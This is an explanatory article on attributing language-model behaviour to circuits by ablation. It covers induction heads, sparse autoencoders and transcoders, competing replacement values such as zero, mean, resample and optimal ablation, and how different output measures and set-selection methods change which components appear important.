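# Attributing a language model's behaviour to a circuit by ablation, and why induction is hard to localise

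## Transformer components, features and the induction mechanism

Ablation-based attribution is a method for finding which parts of a language model produce a given behaviour. A researcher ablates a small set of parts by replacing their activations (the numbers they output on a given text) with an uninformative value, then runs the rest of the model and compares its next-word prediction with the intact model's. If the prediction changes a lot on text that calls for the behaviour, and little elsewhere, the researcher attributes the behaviour to those parts. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare this attempt to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

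Induction, the copying of a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, is hard to localise by ablation. Researchers can describe a minimal version of induction almost completely, down to the matrices, but removing a few components of a large model often leaves much of the behaviour intact.

### From tokens to a prediction

The language models discussed here are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 of them in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied). The same word can be split differently depending on where it appears. For example, "Ralph" may be a single token after a space, but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. The model turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token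 position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to.

Each layer contains an attention block and then an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"). Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after layer i as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of the attention block, m(i) is the output of the MLP block and r(0) is the token's initial vector. "Reading" from the stream just means multiplying it by a matrix, and "writing" to it means adding a vector. The plain addition matters for ablation, since a researcher can take one part's term out of the sum and leave the other terms at that point alone. Later layers then read a different sum, though, so a single removal can alter the output of everything downstream.

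An MLP block works on one token position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down to the size of the stream. The intermediate numbers are the activations of the block's neurons. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

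Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. Each attention block has several, working in parallel. At every position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at each position up to and including it, and converts these scores into weights that sum to one. It then adds up the values using these weights and writes the result into the stream through an output matrix. Saying that a head "attends" to a token means only that the token gets a large weight. Elhage and colleagues stress that this computation has two separable parts. The queries and keys (the QK circuit) determine where information comes from, and the values and output matrix (the OV circuit) determine what information moves and how it affects the destination.

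After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the current position into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the next-token distribution, the model's probability for each possible next token. Adding 1 to a token's logit, with the others unchanged, multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

### Neurons, features and circuits

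Heads and MLP blocks are natural candidates for removal, but they are coarse. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) points out that a large component plays many unrelated roles across different texts, so removing it to test one role disturbs the rest.

Single neurons often have the same fault. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that one neuron in a small one-layer model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition: a network may represent more distinct things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own direction, a particular combination of many neurons. This works reasonably well if only a few are present at once.

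Training can also favour polysemantic neurons without superposition, as a small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose a text contains exactly one of four equally likely features, A to D, each of which determines a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can assign the correct token a probability of 1 when A is present, but must otherwise split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.69.

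Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for pulling the directions apart. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a direction and each f(x) measures how strongly that direction is active on the present text. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the f(x), which pushes most of them to zero. A feature, in the sense used from here on, is a direction learned in this way (or by a transcoder, on which more below) that is active on few inputs and often has a describable meaning. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors and split 512 neurons into anything from 512 to 131,072 features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which came out of a parallel effort, adds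 that in the residual stream there is little reason to expect single coordinates to mean anything in the first place. The number of candidate parts grows quickly: the experiments in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) use one autoencoder for each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and so have 425,984 features to choose from.

An autoencoder describes the activations at one place but not how an MLP block computes its output from its input, and a feature before the block may affect a feature after it through a very large number of neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore trained transcoders, which predict the block's output from its input using a wide layer of sparsely active features. The direct influence of one transcoder feature on a later one at the same token is then the earlier feature's activation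 multiplied by the dot product of its output direction with the later feature's input direction. The activation depends on the text, but the dot product is fixed. In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from an autoencoder. One feature in GPT-2 small responds most to "owsky", "zyk", "kowski" and similar strings, so it seems to detect Polish surnames.

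Both tools are approximations, and sometimes rough ones. Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP block of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to the outputs of later MLP blocks as well as their own. The resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a toy model in which such a transcoder produces the right output but replaces a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. It is also not settled that neurons need replacing. Arora and colleagues found that neurons describe some behaviours as compactly as autoencoder features do, if the neurons are measured before the MLP block projects them back down.

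Arora and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation on a given task. Its nodes are units such as heads, neurons or features, and its edges are causal influences between them. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes, and the relevant nodes may differ from text to text. Attributing a behaviour to a circuit means claiming that the circuit produces the behaviour, or most of it. A circuit is local if it is so small that ablating a few units removes the behaviour and leaves others largely intact. In a distributed mechanism, many units contribute to the behaviour, and ablating any few of them removes only part of it.

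### Induction on a sentence with a repeated name

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". English alone doesn't make "Sally" more likely than any other name after "Aunt", so the prediction must have come from the earlier sentence. This is an example of induction, in which a model that has seen A followed by B in a text predicts B when A appears again.

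Elhage and colleagues worked out how a transformer can do this with two heads, using models with two layers and no MLP blocks. Their account applies to Aunt Sally as follows.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token into the current position. At "Sally", it writes a vector encoding "the previous token was Aunt". The residual stream at "Sally" then contains information about both "Sally" and "Aunt".

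In the second layer, the induction head computes a query at the second "Aunt". Its key at "Sally" comes from the whole stream there, trace included. Write q for the query, K for the matrix that produces keys, s for the vector of "Sally" and t for the trace. Leaving aside the normalisation that most models apply first, the attention score is

q · K(s + t) = q · Ks + q · Kt

The first term compares "Aunt" with "Sally", and there is no particular reason for it to be large. The second compares "Aunt" with a trace of "Aunt", and it will be large if the two heads' weights make a token match its own trace. The head then attends to "Sally", and its OV circuit copies that token forward, raising its logit. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because one head's output enters another's key.

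The evidence for the account in these small models is good. The mechanism should work on random tokens, because the match does not depend on which tokens A and B are. When a sequence of random tokens was repeated three times, the induction heads still attended to the right places. Elhage and colleagues also inspected the weights. A matrix that maps tokens to themselves should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and the induction heads' matrices for matching and copying were both extreme in this respect. Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying, but they do not prove it.

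The name "induction head" dates from the same work. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explained the name by analogy with inductive reasoning (A was followed by B before, so expect B after A again) and extended the study to 34 transformers, some of them far larger. Reading mechanisms off the weights is much harder in models with many layers and MLP blocks, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour, whether or not anyone had traced its mechanism. On repeated random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that following token's probability.

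Real circuits are more complicated than the two-head sketch. After finding a bug in the code behind one diagram, Elhage and colleagues reported that two of their induction heads also used the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens. They also mention a second algorithm, available to models that keep position information in the residual stream, in which an earlier head can fetch the position of the first "Aunt" and a later head can attend to the next position. Kamath and colleagues found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that write a "last token was Aunt" feature at "Sally", much as the sketch calls for. But the heads that then attended to "Sally" appeared to match on something broader, partly that it is a name and partly that it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

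### Why one layer is not enough

An attention score depends only on the vectors at the position attending and the position attended to. In the first layer, the vector at "Sally" contains the token "Sally" and perhaps its position, but nothing about "Aunt", so no choice of weights can make a first-layer head prefer "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. A later head can do this only if an earlier head has added information about "Aunt" to the vector at "Sally".

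One-layer models do copy, but more crudely. Elhage and colleagues found that attention heads in these models learn to raise the probability of earlier tokens that could plausibly come next. Given "Aunt Sally rang Cousin Mary. Aunt", such a head can favour women's names, but it cannot identify Sally as the aunt.

Olsson and colleagues directly tested this explanation of the second layer's role by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key at each position with the key at the position before it, in a learned proportion, so that a single layer had the information a previous-token head would otherwise supply. Ordinary one-layer models never formed induction heads and gained little from a longer context. With mixed keys, one-layer models learned to predict later tokens much better than early ones, as deeper models do.

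*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can solve induction on texts of length n only if the product of its number of heads, embedding dimension and bits of precision grows at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a constant number of heads and dimensions, and with bits of precision that grow only with the logarithm of n.

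The proof uses a problem in which Alice holds a list of bits and Bob holds a position in the list. Bob must name the bit at his position after one message from Alice, and no scheme can guarantee this with a message shorter than the list. The list can be written as text, with a marker just before the bit Bob wants and the same marker at the end, so that a model that solves induction outputs that bit. In a single layer, each head's output is a weighted average, so the terms from Alice's bits can be added up separately from the terms that depend on Bob's marker. Alice could then send only her subtotals and let Bob finish the sum. If the model were small, this message would be shorter than the list, so a small one-layer model cannot solve induction.

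The bound is a weak guide to trained models. Twelve heads, 64 dimensions and 16 bits give a product of 12,288, well above the 512 tokens of context on which Olsson and colleagues measured their models. The altered architecture therefore explains better than the theorem why actual one-layer models fail. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers still suffice for versions of the task in which the match covers several preceding tokens instead of one.

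### What a removal could show

The value of ablation as evidence depends on what a researcher can conclude when removing a few parts eliminates a behaviour, and what they can conclude when it doesn't. Neither answer is obvious, even for the two-head circuit.

Removing the previous-token head from that circuit stops the model from copying "Sally", but the head only records the previous token. Another head uses that record to copy "Sally" to the end of the text. The ablation shows that the behaviour depended on the previous-token head, for those texts and that replacement value. It does not show what the head contributed, or that it serves induction in particular, since many other predictions could use the same record.

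If the behaviour survives the removal of a head, the result is harder to interpret. The head may have played no part, or another head may do the same work, which is plausible because large models contain many induction heads. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) warns, based on experiments with small two-layer models, that knocking out heads can lead researchers to overlook redundancy and dismiss a part that does carry out the function. A model may still predict "Sally" after losing a head that had been matching and copying as the two-head account describes.

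## Choosing what to remove and what to put in its place

To remove the previous-token head from the Aunt Sally circuit, a researcher must choose what kind of unit to ablate, which token positions to ablate it at, what value to substitute for its activation, and where in the computation to substitute it. Published studies differ on all of these choices, and the differences are often large enough to change which parts look important.

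### Units and connections

Most circuit studies ablate attention heads and MLP blocks, though others have ablated layers, neurons, subspaces or sparse features (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*). Smaller units allow more specific claims, but there are many more of them to test, and removing one is more likely to change nothing because other units do similar work.

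A researcher can also ablate a connection. Removing a head's output changes what every later part reads from the residual stream, so it may affect the prediction through many paths. In the two-head circuit, the attention score at "Sally" was q · K(s + t), where t was the trace left by the previous-token head. To cut only the link between the two heads, the researcher computes the induction head's key from s plus a neutral substitute for t, and lets everything else read s + t as usual. If the model then stops predicting "Sally", the prediction depended on that link. Miller and colleagues call this an edge ablation, and call removing a head's whole output a node ablation. A researcher can also isolate an entire chain of connections from input to output, but the number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes this impractical. Even single edges are numerous.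 Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, count 32,491 in GPT-2 small, which has only 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

### Token positions

A head runs at every position in the text, but a circuit may need it at only one or two. In the Aunt Sally example, the previous-token head matters at "Sally" and the induction head at the second "Aunt". Ablating the previous-token head everywhere removes its record at every position, so the prediction could fail because of a loss somewhere other than "Sally". Ablating it only at "Sally" tests the two-head account more cleanly, but misses anything useful the head does elsewhere.

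Li and Janson start each text with the same padding token and leave its position out of their ablations. The token's activations never depend on what follows. Li and Janson treat it as part of the architecture because heads may attend to it when no other token is relevant.

Automatic methods for finding circuits usually pool a part's importance over all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two resulting errors. An edge that helps the prediction at one position and hurts it at another can score near zero. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

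They measured both errors in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the name that occurs only once. For the first error, they ranked edges by a gradient-based estimate of importance, once with positive and negative scores allowed to cancel across positions and once without. The two lists of the top 1% differed in 17.1% of their edges, whereas lists made by the same method from different samples of the data differed in 3.9%. For the second error, the corresponding figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

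They fix this by scoring each edge separately at each position, including edges that run between positions. A head at the second "Aunt" has a separate key edge and value edge from every earlier token, so a position-aware circuit can include the induction head's key at "Sally" and omit its keys everywhere else. On a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, position-aware circuits matched the full model about as well as pooled ones did, while using orders of magnitude fewer edges.

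That task was convenient because every sentence had the same number of tokens. For texts of varying length, Haklay and colleagues define a schema that divides each text into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They then add up the scores within each span. A schema for induction could label the first A, the B and the second A wherever they appear. The circuit then depends on the choice of labels as well as on the model. Haklay and colleagues had language models write and apply the schemas, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human-designed schemas.

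### Four replacement values

A(x) is the activation of a part of the model on text x, M(x) is the intact model's next-token distribution, and M(x; a) is the next-token distribution after the researcher sets that activation to a.

Zero ablation computes

M(x; 0)

and tests how the model does if the part contributes nothing at all. The trouble is that zero may be a value the part never takes. Suppose one coordinate of a head's output is always between 9 and 11. Later layers have adapted to a number near 10, and setting it to zero takes away that constant along with the small variation that depends on the text. The model may then fail badly even if the variation never mattered.

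Mean ablation computes

M(x; E[A(X′)])

where X′ ranges over a chosen set of texts. It keeps whatever is constant across the set and removes what varies, so it tests whether the model needs the part to distinguish these texts from one another. The choice of set therefore matters a great deal. If the right answer were "Sally" in every text, the mean would still promote "Sally", and an important head could look idle. The mean can also be an unfamiliar state. A head that writes a vector u on half the texts and −u on the rest has a mean of zero, which it never writes.

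Resample ablation computes

M(x; A(X′))

where X′ is now a single text drawn independently of x. It tests whether the prediction depends on the part having this text's activation in particular. The part really does take the substituted value on some text, but the rest of the model is still processing x, and the two may conflict. A head might write "Mary" into a stream in which everything else points to "Sally".

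Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It can delete information about the text, as an ablation is meant to. It can also "spoof" later layers by inserting false information, so that they treat the text as a different one or receive a combination of inputs that never occurred in training. In their example, a model distinguishes two equally likely texts with certainty and relies on one part to do so. If that part's information is deleted, a calibrated model would give each answer a probability of one half. The KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the ablated model's distribution is from the original, would be ln 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the activation from the other text, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of one and the divergence is infinite.

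Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson propose as a way to reduce spoofing, computes

M(x; a\*), where a\* is the value of a that minimises E[KL(M(X) ‖ M(X; a))]

The constant a\* is the same for every text, so it carries no information about any one of them. Of all such constants, it damages the model's predictions least on average. Substituting it therefore tests how well the model could have predicted these texts without the part's information.

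No replacement that ignores the text can have a lower expected loss than a\*. Let g(a) be the expected loss when the activation is replaced with the constant a, so that a\* minimises g. Zero and mean ablation each use one particular constant, so neither can have a loss below the minimum of g. Resample ablation draws its value at random, independently of the text, so its expected loss is an average of values of g, which cannot be below the minimum either. If the rest of the model were linear in the activation and the loss were squared error, a\* would be the mean. Real models are far from linear, so Li and Janson search for a\* by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

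A fifth method, counterfactual ablation, takes the replacement from a text that matches x except in the relevant detail, such as the same sentence with different names. This limits conflicts with the rest of the model. But the two texts must line up token by token, which is impossible for many behaviours. For example, inserting "not" into "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later token by one position. The matched text also shares most of its words with x, so its activation can still contain some of the information the ablation was supposed to remove.

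### How far the values disagree

Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification, ablating each of the 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small in turn. The loss gap in the table is the average KL divergence from the intact model.

| Replacement value | Mean loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median part) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
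| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median part, replacing zero with a better constant removes about nine tenths of the damage from ablation. That extra damage can't be due to lost information about the text, because the better constant has no such information either. Zero ablation also ranks the parts in a noticeably different order from counterfactual ablation. Optimal ablation comes closest to the counterfactual ranking, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that its ranking is right, since nobody knows the true importance of the 156 parts.

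The methods still give different results when the researcher keeps a circuit and ablates everything else. When Li and Janson kept 1,000 edges, the best circuits they found under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. They also examined a circuit that other researchers had worked out by hand for the same task. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the manual one. Under the other methods, an automatic search found circuits with fewer edges than the manual one and a loss 84 to 85% lower.

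Li and Janson count this in favour of their method, arguing that careful manual work had probably found the important parts. But the manual circuit may instead have gaps that the fitted constants partly compensate for. They concede that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the model does not normally use for the task, although they think a model is unlikely to have many such unused mechanisms. They also acknowledge that some spoofing can remain, because a part that always carries strong, exact information may have no neutral value. A small gap under optimal ablation is good evidence that a part is unnecessary on the texts tested, while a large gap under zero ablation is much weaker evidence that a part matters.

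### Where to replace a head's output

In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers at a position. The attention block joins them into one vector z of 768 numbers and multiplies it by an output matrix W. The product is a sum with one term per head:

Wz = W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + … + W₁₂z₁₂

Here z₃ contains the 64 numbers from the third head, and W₃ contains the 64 columns of W that act on them. To ablate the third head, the researcher replaces z₃ before the multiplication, which changes the term W₃z₃ but not the other eleven terms.

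Zeroing 64 entries of the product Wz instead of z is an easy mistake, because both have 768 entries and the code runs without an error. But multiplying by W has already mixed the heads, so the edit removes 64 coordinates of every head's contribution and leaves the other 704 coordinates of the third head's contribution in place. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports that an audit of existing code found this error.

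Recent experiments rightly replace a head's output before the output projection. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) does this at the last token, substituting the outputs of chosen heads with those from a run on another text. Li and Janson have a further reason to make the replacement before the projection. A head can write only to a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, so a constant fitted after the projection could push the stream in directions the head can't reach.

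Some architectures need an extra step to split the output by head. Gemma-3, for example, rescales the sum of the heads' contributions, so each head's share depends on all the others. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) computes the scale from the complete sum and applies it to each head's contribution, which makes the shares add up to the rescaled sum.

### Removing a feature

Features need different treatment, because the model never computes them separately. A sparse autoencoder describes an activation x only approximately, so an exact equation needs an error term e(x) for whatever the autoencoder missed:

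x = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + e(x)

To ablate a set S of features, the researcher subtracts their contributions from the original activation:

x_ablated = x − Σ f_i(x)d_i, summed over the features i in S

Subtracting the ablated features' contributions from x leaves the constant b, the other features and the error e(x) in place. Rebuilding the activation from the remaining features drops e(x) too, so any change in the prediction combines the effect of removing the features with the effect of the autoencoder's inaccuracy. If no features are ablated, subtraction returns exactly x and the model behaves normally, whereas rebuilding returns the autoencoder's approximation, which may already change the prediction.

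Zero is a more natural value for a feature than for a head, since a feature is inactive on most texts. Even so, a stream at "Sally" that lacks the feature for names but keeps everything that usually accompanies it may be unlike anything the model processed in training. The researcher can also replace the feature's value with a mean or resampled value c_i by subtracting (f_i(x) − c_i)d_i from the stream. The ablation leaves the error e(x) in place, so if the autoencoder captured only part of what the model represents, the rest remains in e(x) and the behaviour may persist.

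A researcher can also replace the MLP blocks with transcoders and ablate features inside the resulting model, where the effects are easier to trace. But the transcoders now perform the downstream computation, so the result applies primarily to the replacement model, which may match the original only roughly. Adding the transcoders' error back as a fixed vector restores the original output on the text being studied, but a fixed error can't respond to an ablation as the real MLP block would.

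Ablating a feature in the replacement model and ablating it in the original model can give conflicting results about whether a whole step matters. If a transcoder has replaced a two-stage computation with a shortcut, ablating the intermediate feature in the replacement model has no effect, while subtracting it from the original model's activations stops the model from producing the answer. Claims about the original model therefore need to be tested by ablating the original itself.

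### Effects on published circuit scores

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation experiment by six choices. The experimenter chooses the unit, the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate nodes, edges or paths. The experimenter also chooses whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a run on an altered text, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. Ablating the circuit should ruin performance, while ablating everything else should preserve it. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices.

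They then varied the choices for published circuits. Wang and colleagues had published a circuit for indirect object identification in 2023 and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name it preserved:

100 × (logit of right name − logit of wrong name, circuit alone) / (the same difference, full model)

Their circuit scored 87% when they replaced the outputs of heads outside it with mean values at specific token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, which matches the published description of the circuit more closely, the median score rose well above 100%, so the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Resampled values gave lower scores than means, and ablating at every position lowered them again. Computing the mean over a larger sample raised them.

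The score also depended on the order of averaging and dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over prompts before dividing the circuit's average by the full model's. Suppose the full model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 80%, but averaging the two percentages gives 125%. On the real data, averaging the percentages also produced substantially higher scores. Some prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can look respectable even when the circuit matches the model on few individual prompts.

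The replacement value mattered most for a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Under resample ablation its accuracy fell to zero, below the 33% expected from guessing. The substituted activations always came from a text about an athlete in a different sport, so they supplied evidence for a wrong answer, which is a simple form of spoofing. Miller and colleagues point out that this result doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to find where recall happens, not to isolate a complete circuit.

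Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts does not define a unique best circuit. They support this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, whose workings are therefore known. The program computes what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One edge carries only information about position, which is the same for every text. Resample ablation leaves that information unchanged, so the edge counts as unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys it and makes the edge essential. An earlier study had used zero ablation to define the correct circuit but resample ablation to search for it, and its three search algorithms had failed to recover the circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues also defined the circuit with resample ablation and had all three algorithms work on edges, each recovered it perfectly.

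The same reasoning applies to a language model that completes a sentence with a name. A circuit found by zero ablation can include the components that make the model predict a name at all. Mean ablation over sentences that all end in names leaves that prediction in place, so it tests for the components that select the right name. The replacement value also affects where one induction feature in Gemma-2-2B appears to come from.

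Some ablation results stay the same whichever replacement value the researcher picks. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave Gemma-2 (9B) prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", to which the model often replies 7, following the pattern of adding one to each sum. With 16 examples in the prompt, it followed this pattern in 86 of 100 test cases. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six heads with those from a matching prompt of ordinary sums, this fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Ablating six random heads changed little. Replacing the six heads' outputs with zeros, or with their mean outputs over 100 ordinary addition prompts, gave the same results as the original replacement.

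The agreement between the three ablations is strong evidence that the six heads were necessary for adding one on these prompts. Zero ablation could have left the model unable to do arithmetic at all. It didn't, probably because the model has largely worked out the ordinary sum before the heads add their adjustment, so removing the adjustment still leaves a sensible answer. However, the mean and the matched replacement both came from ordinary addition, so they are not fully independent of each other. Accuracy also depends only on which answer the model ranked first, so the three ablations could have changed the probabilities by quite different amounts.

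## Measuring the change in output and selecting a small set

Accuracy is only one way to measure the effect of an ablation. Other measures can rank heads quite differently, so a researcher has to choose a measure before deciding which heads to attribute a behaviour to.

### Four measures of the same change

Suppose a model gives "Sally", "Mary" and "the" probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 after "Aunt", and ablating a head changes these to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. "Sally" is the right answer. Writing p for the original distribution and q for the ablated one, the KL divergence is

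KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) = 0.70 ln(0.70/0.40) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.35) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.25) ≈ 0.19 nats

The log-probability of "Sally" falls by ln(0.70/0.40), or about 0.56 nats. The logit difference between "Sally" and "Mary" equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it falls from ln(0.70/0.20), about 1.25, to ln(0.40/0.35), about 0.13. By this measure, the ablation removes about nine tenths of the model's preference for the right name. Accuracy does not change, because "Sally" still comes first, so the ablation looks harmless if accuracy is the only measure.

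The table adds three other ablations of the same starting distribution, each invented to show where a measure goes wrong.

| Ablated probabilities (Sally, Mary, the) | KL from the original | Change in log-probability of "Sally" | Logit difference, Sally − Mary (originally 1.25) | Is "Sally" first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.56 | 0.13 | Yes |
| 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.19 | +0.26 | 2.56 | Yes |
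| 0.07, 0.02, 0.91 | 1.85 | −2.30 | 1.25 | No |
| 0.37, 0.38, 0.25 | 0.23 | −0.64 | −0.03 | No |

KL divergence doesn't show whether an ablation raised or lowered the probability of the right answer. In the second row, the ablation raised the probability of "Sally", yet the divergence is the same as in the first, so a ranking by KL mixes heads that promote the right answer with heads that suppress it. KL also counts changes unrelated to the behaviour, such as a shift in probability between a comma and a full stop. However, it doesn't require a right answer, so it can be used on any text.

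The change in the right token's log-probability has a sign, but it doesn't show where the lost probability went. A loss of 0.56 nats could mean that probability moved from one aunt's name to another's, or that the whole distribution became flatter.

The logit difference measures only the model's preference between two named tokens. In the third row it is unchanged, although the model now nearly always predicts "the". It suits a task like indirect object identification, where the model chooses between two names, but works poorly on open text because someone has to pick an incorrect token to compare with the correct one.

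Accuracy changes only when another token becomes more probable than the right one. The first and fourth rows are almost the same distribution, but accuracy counts one as a success and the other as a failure. A fall in accuracy can also come from broader damage to the model. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) zeroed a single head in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and average accuracy on two sets of maths problems fell by 81 percentage points. This doesn't show that the head specialises in maths, because accuracy on coding also fell by 63 points, and on word problems the model often just repeated one sentence of its reasoning.

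Longer outputs are also harder to compare. If each model continued its own text, one changed token would alter what the model reads next and make all the later distributions incomparable. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) therefore have the intact model write the response. They then run the intact and ablated models on that text, compute the KL divergence at each token and average it over the response.

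### Why a gradient of the KL divergence is zero

Real ablations cost a model run each, so researchers often estimate them from gradients. For KL divergence the simplest such estimate fails completely. Let q(t) be the next-token distribution after moving a head's output a fraction t of the way from its own value to the replacement value. Then

d/dt KL(p ‖ q(t)) = −Σ pᵢ qᵢ′(t) / qᵢ(t)

At t = 0 the two distributions are equal, so pᵢ/qᵢ is 1 and the derivative is −Σ qᵢ′(0). Probabilities always add up to 1, so their rates of change add up to 0, and the derivative is zero for every head, however much damage the full ablation does.

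The same thing follows from the shape of the curve. KL divergence is never negative and is zero for the intact model, so it is at its minimum there and its slope is zero. In the worked example, moving the distribution a tenth of the way to its ablated value gives (0.67, 0.215, 0.115). The KL divergence is then 0.0022 nats, about one eighty-fifth of the full 0.19, while the log-probability of "Sally" has fallen by 0.044 nats, about one thirteenth of its full loss. A linear approximation at the intact model gives a rough estimate of the change in log-probability, but its estimate of the change in KL is zero.

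Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, noted this limit and used task measures such as the logit difference instead. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, wanted the KL divergence for 100 sparse-autoencoder features, and so actually ablated each one. The first results on indirect object identification were still mostly zeros, but for a different reason. Elimadi had ablated the features only at the last token, where 98 of the 100 were never active. Ablating them at the positions of the names as well fixed this.

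### The number of possible sets

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 481 million sets of five. If testing one set took a tenth of a second, the pairs would take 17 minutes and the triples 13.5 hours, but the sets of five would take a year and a half. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, which form about nine trillion sets of five.

Nobody searches these sets exhaustively. The usual shortcut is to score each part and pick the highest-scoring ones, which works well only if the effect of removing a set is close to the sum of its members' scores. This condition can fail in several ways. In the two-head circuit for "Aunt Sally", removing either the previous-token head or the induction head stops the copying, and removing both does no further harm, so adding their scores counts the same loss twice. If two induction heads can each do the copying alone, the copying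 stops only when both are removed, so the sum of their individual scores is far too small.

Even when heads do not interact, the choice of measure can make their separate effects add up to something other than their joint effect. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the logit lead of "Sally" over its only rival, and the lead would be zero without them. Removing one head lowers the lead by 3 and removing both lowers it by 6, as the sum predicts. But the probability of "Sally" falls from 99.8% to 95.3% without one head and to 50% without both. The two single drops of 4.5 points add up to 9, while the joint drop is almost 50. The discussion of compensation below covers how far this applies when dozens of heads each contribute a little.

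### Ablating one part at a time

The most direct method is to ablate each part alone, record the change in output, and select the parts with the largest effects. This takes one evaluation per part, which means 144 for the heads of GPT-2 small and 32,491 for its edges. A greedy search handles interactions between parts somewhat better. It ablates the part with the largest effect, retests all the remaining parts with that one still ablated, and repeats until the set is large enough.

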